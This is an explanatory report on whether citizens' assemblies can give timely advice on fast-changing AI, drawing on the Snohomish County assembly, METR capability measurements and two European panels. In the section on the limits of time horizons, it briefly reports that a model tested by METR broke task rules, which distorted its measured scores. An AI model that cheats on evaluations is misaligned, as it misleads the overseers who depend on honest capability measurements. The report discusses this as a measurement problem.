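# Can Slow Public Deliberation Keep Pace with Rapid AI Change?

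## The objection: how long assemblies take and how fast AI changes

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lottery to mirror the wider population in age, sex, education and other traits, who study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations to a public authority. Smaller or shorter versions are called panels or juries. British Columbia convened an assembly on its voting system in 2004, Ireland convened one in 2016 that considered abortion, and France convened one on climate policy in 2019. In the 2020s, some public bodies began putting questions about artificial intelligence to such groups.

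Unlike people answering an opinion poll, members of an assembly hear evidence, give reasons to one another and may change their minds before they decide. This deliberation is slow. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) changes within months or weeks, so critics conclude that an assembly's advice on AI will be out of date when it arrives. The strength of this objection depends on how long assemblies take and how fast AI changes, both of which researchers have measured. It also depends on how closely the usefulness of advice is tied to what AI systems can do, which is much harder to measure.

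### From lottery to official reply

Snohomish County, which has some 870,000 people and lies north of Seattle, ran an assembly in spring 2026 on how its own government should use AI. An assembly starts with a mandate from an authority, which sets the question and the kind of answer the assembly may give. Here the mandate came from the county council, which voted 3–1 in July 2025 to seek rules for government AI through an assembly, according to *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, The Herald.

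Recruitment followed in early 2026. Civic Genius, the nonprofit that ran the assembly, posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and used software to draw a representative sample. The organisers report in the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* that 40 residents began work on the weekend of 2 May, but reporters who followed the meetings counted 29. Before the first meeting, organisers also have to find speakers, write briefing material and plan the agenda.

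In the learning stage that followed, specialists in technology, law and government briefed the members and took questions, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). The members also reviewed a list of AI tools the county already had, including Microsoft Copilot, licence-plate cameras, and Cora, which helps emergency-call operators decide what to ask. They then held discussions in small groups, acted out scenes (in one, a caller having a heart attack struggles with an obtuse automated operator), and posted draft proposals on the classroom walls for others to annotate. One group wanted the county to stop using any AI system whose error rate in an audit exceeded 15%, while others thought 5% was more appropriate.

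The assembly met for six days over three weekends, and on the last day the members voted anonymously on their phones. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reported that 35 of more than 50 proposals received the 80% support needed to pass. The members asked that humans always make the final decision, that staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and that the county set up an oversight board of technical experts, residents and employees. One member had the objection about time in mind, telling KNKX that the board would matter because new issues would emerge that the assembly had no time to consider.

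The final stage is the official response. A group from the assembly was due to present the report to the council on 8 July, and The Herald expected the council to say which proposals it would adopt and why. Councilmember Jared Mead, a sponsor of the project, told Sanford that the council probably could not adopt all of them but that just filing them away would be a disappointment. About twelve months passed between the council's vote and the report, and the meetings took up only five weeks of that time.

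### How long assemblies take

The fullest evidence on durations comes from a 2020 study by Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The study drew on 289 processes that public authorities had commissioned between 1986 and 2019. Recruitment took three to eight weeks where organisers used a two-stage lottery, as Snohomish County did, sending random invitations and then holding a draw among the people who replied. In nearly all the cases with data, organisers spent at least five weeks preparing before the first meeting, and in about half they spent 12 weeks or more. They can recruit and prepare at the same time.

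The meeting phase varies much more in length. On average, full citizens' assemblies met for 18.8 days spread over 47 weeks, while juries and panels met for 4.1 days over five weeks. Most processes took around six to seven months in total, including recruitment and preparation.

Critics and defenders both quote these averages loosely. The 47-week average covers only the time from the first meeting to the last, so a full assembly with twelve weeks of preparation takes about 59 weeks. The figure of six to seven months mostly describes juries and panels, which are the most common type. Snohomish County's assembly, which met for six days over five weeks, was closer to a jury in the OECD's terms.

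The data also end in 2019, before the pandemic and ChatGPT. Later cases suggest that the 47 weeks reflect habit more than necessity. France's convention on the end of life held 27 days of meetings in less than four months, from December 2022 to April 2023, which is more deliberation than the OECD's average assembly in about a third of the time. In Snohomish County, by contrast, the meetings were quick, but about nine months passed between the council's vote and the first meeting.

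Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report a common finding that a rushed process leads to a rushed decision, and that members need time together to build trust and grapple with the issue. They also reprint a checklist from the Kettering Foundation, an American foundation that studies democracy, under which an issue is unsuitable for public deliberation if it "requires an immediate response". Advocates of deliberation thus concede part of the objection. The same checklist recommends deliberation where choices have no clear right answers and where citizens have not yet had the chance to consider the long-term consequences. Many questions about AI fit that description, and some are also urgent.

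### How fast AI changes

The best-known measure of the pace of AI is the time horizon, which METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a large set of tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A system with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours. The four hours are the person's working time, and when AI systems succeed they are usually several times faster than people.

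The doubling time is how long the time horizon of the best systems takes to double. METR's first estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* gives recalculated doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The most recent figure, on Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking*, is about 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days). It uses METR's data file as read on 6 October 2026, but METR had last logged an update in May, so the estimate leaves out every frontier model since then.

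If the time horizon doubles every *D* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) during an assembly that lasts *t* days. With *D* at 129, the horizon grows about threefold in six months (182 days, or 1.4 doublings) or seven months (213 days, or 1.65 doublings). It grows nearly sixfold in 47 weeks (329 days, or 2.55 doublings). The table gives the same calculation for METR's faster and slower estimates.

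| Period | Growth if *D* = 89 days | Growth if *D* = 129 days | Growth if *D* = 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks (meetings of an average jury or panel) | 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 6 months | 4.1× | 2.7× | 1.9× |
| 7 months | 5.3× | 3.1× | 2.1× |
| 47 weeks (meetings of an average full assembly) | 13× | 5.9× | 3.2× |
| 59 weeks (the same, with 12 weeks of preparation) | 25× | 9.2× | 4.3× |

The confidence interval alone puts the 47-week figure between about four and nine. But even on the slowest estimate, the time horizon roughly doubles during a typical process, which is enough to support the critics' claim that the technology changes a lot while an assembly is at work.

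The pace may have quickened again, but this is uncertain. In November 2026 METR estimated that progress on a benchmark measure at the AI company Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR also thought AI itself probably drove much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can hardly check the broader conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

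### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), noted that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for another kind of work, in which a system must operate a computer by looking at the screen. The author also warned that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over to AI.

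The estimates become unreliable for the longest tasks. METR warns of this for anything above 16 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long. Cheating makes the estimates even less reliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model broke the rules of some tasks. METR calculated its horizon in three ways and endorsed none of the results. According to Metavert, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

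On 20 November 2026 METR published a new round of measurements, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also stress that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains in some abilities and weaker results where a task called for judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

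Independent analysts have also tested the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in those times could shift an individual horizon by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate, which the table depends on, is therefore more reliable than any single model's score. But "sixfold" does not stand for a fixed amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) showed that a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

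The writer Ramez Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside two AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts. If Naam is right, the working conditions that an assembly deliberates about still change, but more slowly than the benchmark.

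### Why advice does not age at the same rate

Suppose the best systems' time horizon is six times longer when an assembly closes than when it opened. The effect on the assembly's advice depends on what each recommendation assumes about the systems' abilities. The Snohomish members want the county to tell residents whenever they are dealing with an AI system, which makes as much sense at a horizon of one month as at a horizon of one hour. A ban on automated emergency operators would be more vulnerable if the only reason for it were that such systems misunderstand frightened callers. That reason would no longer hold once the systems understood them well, and METR's curve for software tasks does not show when that will happen.

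Advice can also become outdated faster than the trend in time horizons suggests. If a recommendation assumes that no AI system can do a certain thing, a single new model can invalidate it in a day, even if that model's time horizon is barely longer than its predecessor's.

How outdated an assembly's information is also depends on when its expert briefings took place, and these come late in the process. In Snohomish County they began in May 2026, about ten weeks before the presentation in July. At a doubling time of 129 days, the horizon grows by nearly half in those ten weeks, compared with about sevenfold over the whole year from the council's vote. A critic who uses the full length of the process to show that the members' information was stale therefore overstates the case considerably. The full length is the right measure for a different complaint, that the authority waited too long for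 an answer.

### The argument in steps

With the numbers in place, the objection runs as follows.

1. A citizens' assembly takes at least half a year, and often more than a year, from the decision to hold it to its report.
2. In that time the abilities and uses of frontier AI change substantially.
3. Good advice about AI depends on what AI systems can do, and how people use them, at the moment when an authority acts on the advice.
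4. Companies and governments go on making decisions about AI in the meantime.
5. Therefore an assembly's advice on AI will be out of date, or too late, when it arrives.

The evidence for the first two steps is good, though there is some room for shorter processes. The fourth step is usually true, but a council or a parliament can hold a decision open until its assembly reports. The argument depends mostly on the third step, which must be true of all advice on AI because the conclusion covers all of it. The disclosure rule in Snohomish County is already a counterexample. The argument still supports a more modest conclusion, that assemblies are a poor source of advice on technical details that change quickly.

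### Older forms of the complaint

Writers on technology made similar arguments long before modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science policy, described a dilemma. While a technology is young, society can steer it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, firms and users depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. The dilemma supports critics of assemblies less than they might hope, because a quicker assembly would know less about the technology's effects. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that people can easily correct later, which depends on how an authority frames a decision as much as on when it decides.

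Lawyers call the law's lag behind technology the "pacing problem", a term that the American law professor Gary Marchant and two co-editors used in the subtitle of a 2011 book on the oversight of emerging technologies. Marchant attributed the problem to two causes, neither specific to lotteries or assemblies: many statutes assume that technology stands still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust.

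The political theorist Sheldon Wolin made the most general version of the argument in his essay "What Time Is It?" (1997). He argued that democratic politics needs time because people who disagree have to hear one another out and look for terms on which they can live together. The economy and popular culture run on rapid innovation and replacement, and their pace crowds out this slower process. If Wolin is right, slowness is part of democratic judgement, and organisers cannot fit the same deliberation into a week. But Wolin was defending democracy, and someone who accepts his argument could conclude that the economy should sometimes wait for democratic decisions.

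### Three ways advice expires

"Out of date" covers several different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A recommendation has an outdated premise when a fact it relied on is no longer true. For example, the members' briefing may have been accurate when they received it, but a new model has since done what the experts said was years away. The risk grows with the time between the briefing and the decision. Updating the evidence can help if somebody still has the authority to reconsider the recommendation.

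A recommendation is an outdated measure when its aim still holds but the rule or tool it proposes no longer achieves that aim. The debate over a 15% or a 5% error rate in Snohomish County shows how this could happen. The aim of not depending on unreliable systems will last, but a fixed percentage may stop serving it, because errors in drafting letters and errors in a week of casework differ greatly in seriousness. With casework, an auditor may struggle even to say what counts as one error. Laws that identify dangerous AI models by the amount of computation used to train them have the same weakness, since newer methods can make models more capable without using more training computation. The risk lasts as long as the rule is in force, so a quick process can produce an outdated measure too.

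A missed decision occurs when a recommendation arrives after the choice it was meant to inform. The members in Snohomish County met this problem on their first weekend, when one of them looked over the list of AI tools already in use and asked, with an expletive, why the group was there at all.

Something similar happened when several members wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres. The facilitators steered them back to the mandate, but a few members wrote a list of environmental proposals in their own time, which went into the final report as an appendix. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*, reported on 25 June that the council had paused data centre development, about two weeks before the assembly was due to present. The members' list came too late for that decision, but it was in time for the permanent policies, which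 the council was to work out during a pause of at least six months.

### Legislatures are slow too

Anyone who raises this objection to assemblies has to explain why it doesn't apply equally to parliaments. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, a little over 39 months later. Most of its obligations took effect later still. An average full assembly takes much less time than that. During those 39 months, the time horizon of the best AI systems grew about seventyfold on METR's slowest estimate, a doubling every 196 days.

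France's convention on the end of life finished in April 2023, after less than four months of meetings. The National Assembly first passed a bill on assisted dying in May 2025, more than two years later. If the convention's advice had become outdated by then, the members' deliberation would have accounted for only a small part of the delay.

The comparison only partly answers the objection, because an assembly's time is added to the legislature's unless officials draft while the members deliberate. In Snohomish County, public hearings and votes still remained after the assembly's year of work.

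Parliaments also stay in session, whereas most assemblies dissolve once they report. The Commission's draft of the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The Parliament and the member states added them during the negotiations, much of this after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An assembly that had reported in 2021 could not have reconvened itself to do the same. Legislatures can act fast when they choose to, as the Snohomish council did with its emergency pause, while an ordinary assembly has no emergency procedure. Assemblies take no longer than laws from start to finish, but their weakness is that they seldom get to revise their recommendations.

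### Five replies

Defenders of public deliberation answer the objection in five ways. Some would give assemblies a principle-level mandate, under which members set aims and limits while officials choose the means and update them. This mainly guards against outdated measures. Others would make the assembly a permanent panel that replaces its members on a schedule and can revisit a recommendation when the facts change. A third group would reserve assemblies for lasting questions, such as who should decide about AI and how much risk is acceptable, arguing that new models do not settle these. A fourth group wants faster deliberation so that advice arrives before the decision, for instance through AI-mediated consultation, in which AI systems question people, summarise their views or draft common statements. The fifth answer is to slow the technology, and some 2026 proposals would hold back frontier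 AI until the public has had its say.

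## Two European panels, on virtual worlds (2023) and AI (2024): what went out of date

If asking a panel for principles protects its advice from rapid change, advice from a few years ago should still apply. Two European panels are now old enough to test this. The European Commission, the EU's executive, convened one on virtual worlds in 2023, and Belgium's foreign ministry convened one on AI in 2024. Both panels considered broad questions, and Missions Publiques, a French consultancy specialising in citizen participation, helped run both.

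### The panel on virtual worlds

The Commission used "virtual worlds" to mean three-dimensional online environments that people enter through a headset or a screen. Companies called the idea the metaverse, and Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 to show its commitment to it. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026), a study by two researchers who observed both panels, quotes Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, as calling the metaverse "one of the pressing challenges ahead of us" in 2022.

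Recruiters for the virtual worlds panel looked for 150 people from all 27 member states, mostly by dialling random telephone numbers, and reserved a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25. According to the European Commission's *European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023), 139 people came to the first of the three weekends and 127 to the last. The Commission asked them for a vision, principles and actions to guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds".

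On the first weekend, in Brussels in February 2023, the members tried headsets at an exhibition and made collages of the best and worst virtual worlds they could imagine for 2050. In March they met online as avatars in a virtual world. They returned to Brussels in April, where 12 working groups wrote 23 recommendations and the members rated each one from 1 to 6. All 23 received similar support.

The members' recommendations for understandable consent forms, access for everyone and green energy would suit almost any online service. Other proposals depended on virtual worlds becoming common, such as harmonised training for jobs in them and certificates for the companies that run them. Agence Europe's *Virtual worlds, a random sample of citizens recommends regular reviews* (2023) reports that the members also asked the EU to review its guidelines regularly, so they evidently expected some rules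 to go out of date.

The Commission adopted its policy paper on 11 July 2023, eleven weeks after the panel's last session. According to EUbusiness, the paper proposed ten actions, including a "toolbox" for citizens and a research partnership with industry. Accounts differ on how much the panel influenced the paper. According to *Virtual worlds for everyone*, an article on a German website about citizens' assemblies, the panel's 23 recommendations largely inspired the paper. Petit and Oleart found that the Commission mostly kept the panel's input separate and cited it where it supported the Commission's own arguments. Either way, the advice arrived in time for the policy, which the Commission adopted four and a half months after the panel's first session.

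### What became of the metaverse

Meta was the metaverse's biggest backer, and it has since retreated. In December 2025 it confirmed that it was cutting metaverse resources and expected most of the savings to go to AI glasses and other wearables (Fortune, 2025). Early in 2026 it cut more than 1,500 jobs in Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets. On 17 March it told users that Horizon Worlds, its main virtual world, would stop working on headsets in June, but it reversed this about a day later when fans complained. Ahmad (2026) reports in *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash* that the headset version will have limited support while the company concentrates on phones.

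Meta's Reality Labs division lost about $88 billion between late 2020 and mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). It lost another $4.1 billion in the third quarter, when headset sales fell. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said new virtual-reality devices would now have to wait for "major breakthroughs", according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). The company still plans to sell virtual-reality glasses for $1,300 from spring 2027.

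The EU has continued its virtual worlds policy even though enthusiasm for the technology has faded. In 2023 the Commission hoped to start the research partnership in 2025, and it did so that December. The European Commission (2025) plans to spend up to €200 million on it, and the members, led by the German engineering company Siemens, will add at least as much by 2030. Their projects include training for surgeons, three-dimensional lessons for schools and "digital twins" (computer models of real machines or buildings). The Commission says the panel's 23 recommendations guide the work. It also still cites a forecast that the world market will grow from €27 billion in 2022 to more than €800 billion by 2030.

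*Mapping EU Strengths and Global Interdependencies* (Abendroth Dias, Soguero Escuer and De Prato, 2026), a report from the Commission's research centre, found that the creative industries, tourism and retail had gone furthest in adopting virtual worlds. Healthcare, aerospace and energy-intensive industry used them much less.

### Whether slowness was to blame

Virtual worlds developed more slowly than forecast. Meta's retreat from them became clear more than two years after the 2023 panel finished, so a panel that had done all its work in one week of February 2023 would have relied on the same expectations. Waiting would probably have helped more than working faster. ChatGPT had appeared three months before the first session, and by early 2024 the Belgian government had chosen AI as the subject of its own panel.

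The Commission held a panel on virtual worlds because officials were already preparing an initiative on them. What residents wanted to discuss had little to do with the choice. According to Petit and Oleart, the Commission took its panel topics from policies already under way, and the choice also depended on which departments were willing to take part. Missions Publiques had also lobbied for a panel on technology.

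The members could hardly correct this, because they were asked only how virtual worlds would develop, on the assumption that they would. Nobody had invited them to answer that the EU should put its money and attention elsewhere. This was an outdated premise in the sense used earlier, but it came from the mandate rather than the experts' briefing, so fresher evidence would not have removed it.

The mandate's focus on principles did not keep the panel's work from losing relevance either. "Virtual worlds should be accessible to all" is as reasonable in 2026 as it was in 2023, but far fewer decisions depend on it than the European Commission expected. Somebody in authority could still apply the members' views on consent and privacy to AI services. It may also be too early to dismiss the rest, because the Commission wrote in 2023 that virtual worlds would take many years to mature, and the collages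 looked ahead to 2050.

### The Belgian panel on AI

In the first half of 2024, Belgium chaired the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws. Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, used the occasion to bring together 60 Belgians to discuss AI, and hoped their views would inform both Belgian and EU policy. The organisers sent 16,200 letters and chose the members from the roughly 1,100 people who replied. Only three members dropped out.

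The panel met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April. On the first weekend, members watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications and chose themes to discuss. They worked through those themes in March, and in April they wrote and approved nine key messages. The organisers had asked them how they saw the development of AI in Europe, what its risks and opportunities were, and what European politicians and companies should concentrate on over the next five years.

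The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) explains that the organisers kept the mandate broad because knowledge about AI was advancing fast and they did not want the members to dwell on technical points that "could quickly become obsolete". They therefore asked for a vision of how AI might develop, not recommendations on what the EU should do. They also left out explanations of how AI works, because they regarded the members' expertise as "social and human, not technological".

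Two EU decisions matter for judging whether the panel was on time: the AI Act and the strategic agenda, in which national leaders set the EU's priorities for 2024 to 2029.

| Date | The panel | The EU |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2023 | | Negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act |
| 9 January 2024 | Organisers send the invitations | |
| 24–25 February | First weekend | |
| 13 March | | The European Parliament approves the Act |
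| 23–24 March | Second weekend | |
| 20–21 April | Third weekend; members approve the nine messages | |
| 21 May | | The member states give the Act final approval |
| 25 May | Members present the messages | |
| 27 June | | National leaders adopt the strategic agenda |

The organisers posted the first invitation a month after the political agreement on the AI Act, so even a panel that finished immediately would have been too late to influence the Act's main terms. Deliberation took eight weeks, and the whole process less than five months. The panel was late for the Act because of its starting date, which followed from the timing of Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU.

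The AI panel was only just in time for the strategic agenda. Much of the drafting was over by the time of the ceremony, and national leaders adopted the agenda 33 days later. The agenda lists AI among the technologies in which the EU should build up its own capacity, which the panel's members had asked for. Many governments had asked for the same thing, so this overlap is weak evidence that the panel had any effect.

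### The nine messages in late 2026

Changes in AI since the 2024 panel ended have severely tested its messages. If the time horizon of the best systems kept doubling every 129 days, it grew about 170-fold between April 2024 and December 2026. On the slowest estimate, a doubling every 196 days, it grew about 30-fold.

The table separates each message into the fact it relied on, the value the members expressed and the main measures they proposed. The last column shows what has gone out of date, using the three kinds of failure defined earlier. The grades are this report's own judgments, and another reader could reasonably grade several differently.

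| Message | Factual premise | Value | Measures | What has expired by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Work | AI will change about 60% of workers' jobs, and 7% of jobs will disappear | AI should help people without replacing them | Retraining, perhaps paid for by a robot tax | Nothing; the forecast has no date, so events cannot yet contradict it |
| 2. Learning | AI is everywhere, and teachers lack tools and clear guidelines | Critical thinking and human skills | AI in the curriculum, information campaigns, a minimum age for some applications | Nothing clear |
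| 3. Economy and power | A few companies, mostly outside Europe, control the development of AI | No monopolies; a fair share of the gains | Tax profits from AI, study a basic income, help several European firms to grow | Nothing; American companies still make the most capable models |
| 4. Research | AI speeds up research, but young researchers leave for the United States | AI for the common good | Supercomputers for start-ups; health data for health professionals only | Missed decisions on both measures |
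| 5. Environment | Climate goals overlook AI's footprint | An AI system's benefits should justify its footprint | An eco-label; fines for uses that fail an assessment | Nothing, but the premise was doubtful from the start |
| 6. Deepfakes | People can hardly tell fakes from real images, and the AI Act treats deepfakes as low risk | People should be able to trust what they see | Treat deepfakes as high risk, label AI-generated images, teach people to recognise fakes | Missed decision on risk level and labels; outdated measure on recognising fakes |
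| 7. Europe's position | The EU depends on foreign AI, and its investment plans are unclear | Privacy, transparency and autonomy | More investment, faster decisions, a European search engine | Outdated premise in part: in 2025 the Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI |
| 8. Global agreements | No global agreements on AI exist | Leave no one behind; use AI without harm | The EU takes the lead, and willing countries sign first | Outdated premise within a month |
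| 9. Human in the loop | People fear losing human contact despite existing rules | People stay responsible for decisions | People take part throughout a decision, not only at the end | Measure under strain |

None of the nine values has gone out of date. All the failures are in the facts and the measures, as supporters of principle-level mandates would predict. But new AI abilities caused few of these failures, and several were there from the beginning.

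In the forecast about jobs, for example, the members credited both figures to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF did estimate in January 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies. But the 7% matches a 2023 estimate by the investment bank Goldman Sachs of the share of American jobs that AI could replace, so somebody probably mixed up the two sources. The climate premise has a similar flaw. The EU's targets already cover emissions from the power stations that supply European data centres, although not from those that supply data centres abroad. In both cases, a slower process with more fact-checking would have served the members better than a faster one.

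The claim that no global agreements existed was the first to go out of date. On 17 May 2024, 26 days after the members approved the text and eight days before they presented it, the Council of Europe adopted a binding treaty on AI. (The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU.) Countries outside Europe may join, though a treaty open to the world is arguably not yet a global one. The members' proposed method has held up better. Citing the treaty on landmines, they suggested that willing countries sign first and others join later, which is how the new treaty works.

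The members disagreed most sharply with EU law over deepfakes. They were surprised to learn that the AI Act put deepfakes in a low-risk category, and they wanted them moved to the high-risk category, which brings much stricter duties. But negotiators had settled the categories before the panel existed. The Act also already included the labels that the members requested, with duties due to apply from August 2026. Other governments have moved faster from deliberation to law, as Taiwan did in 2024.

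The missed decision on deepfakes could still be revisited, because the Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses. An official could raise the members' proposal at any of these reviews, but the members could not, because their panel had dissolved. Their hope that people could learn to recognise deepfakes is more clearly out of date. They wrote in the same message that telling real images from fakes was becoming difficult or even impossible, and the fakes have improved since.

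In the last message, the members wanted people to be involved throughout any decision that uses AI, and gave doctors and lenders as examples. A doctor can follow each step when a system suggests one diagnosis. But when a system takes hundreds of steps in a few minutes, requiring a person to follow them all removes most of the benefit, and having a person approve only the result gives the members less than they asked for. Human involvement is still a valid aim, but officials would need another way to achieve it.

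### Which decisions the messages would have changed

Values can last simply because they rule nothing out. Hardly any politician would argue that AI should harm the public or replace people without helping them. A fairer test of each message is whether following it would have changed anyone's decision.

The slogan about work does badly on this test, since the members accepted that some jobs would disappear. The text beneath it is more specific. If AI saves nurses time on paperwork, the members wanted that time to go to patients, not to new work pressure or staff cuts. A hospital manager who planned to save money by cutting posts would have to drop the plan. The message on learning also includes a usable rule that students should be free to use AI or not, so a ministry could neither ban it nor make it compulsory.

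On economic power, the members rejected the idea of backing a single European champion, because it would create a new monopoly and Europe would lose all the knowledge if a foreign company bought the firm. They preferred several competing firms. That preference would change a choice in industrial policy, and it doesn't depend on what any AI system can do. The members still called the theme of economic power unfinished and proposed a separate panel on it.

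The call for more research would have changed very little, because the Commission had already promised start-ups access to supercomputers in January 2024. The members made a stronger demand in the same message, that only health professionals should have access to a central store of health data, and they explicitly excluded companies. This contradicted a law that EU negotiators had agreed on in March 2024, between the first two weekends, which lets companies apply to use health data for research. But the demand appears in a subsection of a message about the promise of science.

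The members would accept the environmental footprint of AI that saves lives but penalise suppliers of useless applications. Officials could act on this only if they could measure usefulness and say who pays. One member objected to the proposal over who pays, asking whether the polluter was the developer or the user.

The message on Europe's position is the weakest. The members wanted the EU to compete with other powers, decide faster and defend its values with a strict legal framework. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, partly to help European companies. Supporters of the delay could quote the members on competition, and opponents could quote them on strict rules. The members did not rank these aims, so their message would not have settled the dispute.

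The one change from the message on global agreements would have been advice to EU diplomats not to wait for every country. The deepfakes message would have changed the most if it had arrived before December 2023.

"Human in the loop" has a clear meaning in some fields but not in others. A bank would fail the members' test if software decided on loans and an employee merely signed at the end. In defence, the most important question is whether a person must approve each attack. FPS Foreign Affairs summarises the panel as firmly holding that a human must always take part in the decision, above all before a bombing. The members' own text is looser. They could accept a decision by a machine if people intervened "in the input phase" and controlled the data, which an army could do without a person approving each attack.

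Most of the headlines, and the message on Europe's position, lasted because they are broad and empty. But several narrower statements that would have constrained somebody have lasted as well. They concern how to use the time AI saves, whether schools may ban AI, and whether to back one company or several. On each question, the panelists chose between two options that both had supporters.

### The charge of citizenwashing

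Petit and Oleart describe the panels as "citizenwashing", a more serious accusation than vagueness. They use the term for an authority that creates the illusion of acting for a representative group of people while giving their views no real chance of influence. They argue that both panels built support for policies that the EU already had and that large technology companies had helped to shape. If they are right, nobody intended to use the panels' advice, so it hardly matters whether it was out of date.

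The researchers attended all three sessions of each panel, took field notes, and spoke with organisers, facilitators and members. They also sorted the recommendations by theme and recorded which organisations the speakers came from. Their evidence covers how the organisers framed the subject and ran the discussions, and what the panels produced.

The researchers point out that neither panel could ask whether the technology should be developed at all. They also describe how the organisers of the virtual worlds panel showed a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without critical comment. In Belgium, over 40 experts took part, but the researchers found no trade unions or digital-rights groups among them. When a member asked why a discussion of AI in war had not mentioned Israel, a moderator cut the question short. The organisers also changed their choice of speakers for the last weekend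 because they thought the members had become too critical of AI.

That last detail affects how to interpret the organisers' own survey. Members' trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 during the panel, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union presents these changes as proof that panels transform people's views. The survey had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from discussion and how much from the choice of speakers.

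The study has limits, some of which Petit and Oleart acknowledge. They could not sit in on every working group, and in Belgium they followed only the French-speaking ones, although interpreters covered the plenary sessions. Their method depends on judgement, and one of them coded the recommendations while the other checked the coding. They also had no similar panel with different speakers for comparison. If members end up agreeing with EU policy, the organisers may have steered them or they may have found the policy sensible, and the researchers accept that agreement alone does not prove either explanation.

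Their case is weakest on what the Belgian panel produced, which did more than echo official policy. They describe its economic ideas as mostly about private investment, low taxes and partnerships with business, and say it paid little attention to the environment. Yet the members proposed taxing profits from AI, called monopolies unsustainable, and wanted the power to force companies to withdraw systems that break European rules. The members also devoted a separate message to the environment, with financial penalties, and openly rejected the AI Act's classification of deepfakes.

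The charge fits the virtual worlds panel better. Petit and Oleart found that only one of its 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation and one mentioned penalties, while more than a quarter concerned research, innovation, development and the labour market. In 2025 the Commission claimed that the recommendations guide an industry-led partnership, which is at least the kind of use the researchers warn about.

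### For and against a broad mandate

The Belgian organisers rightly feared that technical details would date quickly, and their own report contains an example. They tested whether AI could summarise the discussions, and described the model they used, GPT-4-32k, as the most advanced version of GPT, able to take in a very large amount of text. But OpenAI had announced a version with four times that capacity in November 2023, before the panel first met. A recommendation that relied on such a detail would already have been out of date when the panel made it.

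There are other arguments for breadth. Panel members know more about what they want from hospitals, schools and employers than about how a model works. A general aim also leaves officials free to change how they pursue it, and an open question lets members raise matters that lawmakers have missed. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told the ministry that some of the panel's ideas were already in the Act but others, such as rethinking education, were new.

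A broad message can also remain useful after a change of government. At the ceremony on 25 May, Belgium's prime minister told the members, "Now it is up to us to continue the work", according to FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. Fifteen days later, the prime minister's party lost heavily in the national election, and the prime minister resigned. A detailed plan agreed with that government might have been dropped, but the next government could still use a general statement of what Belgians wanted.

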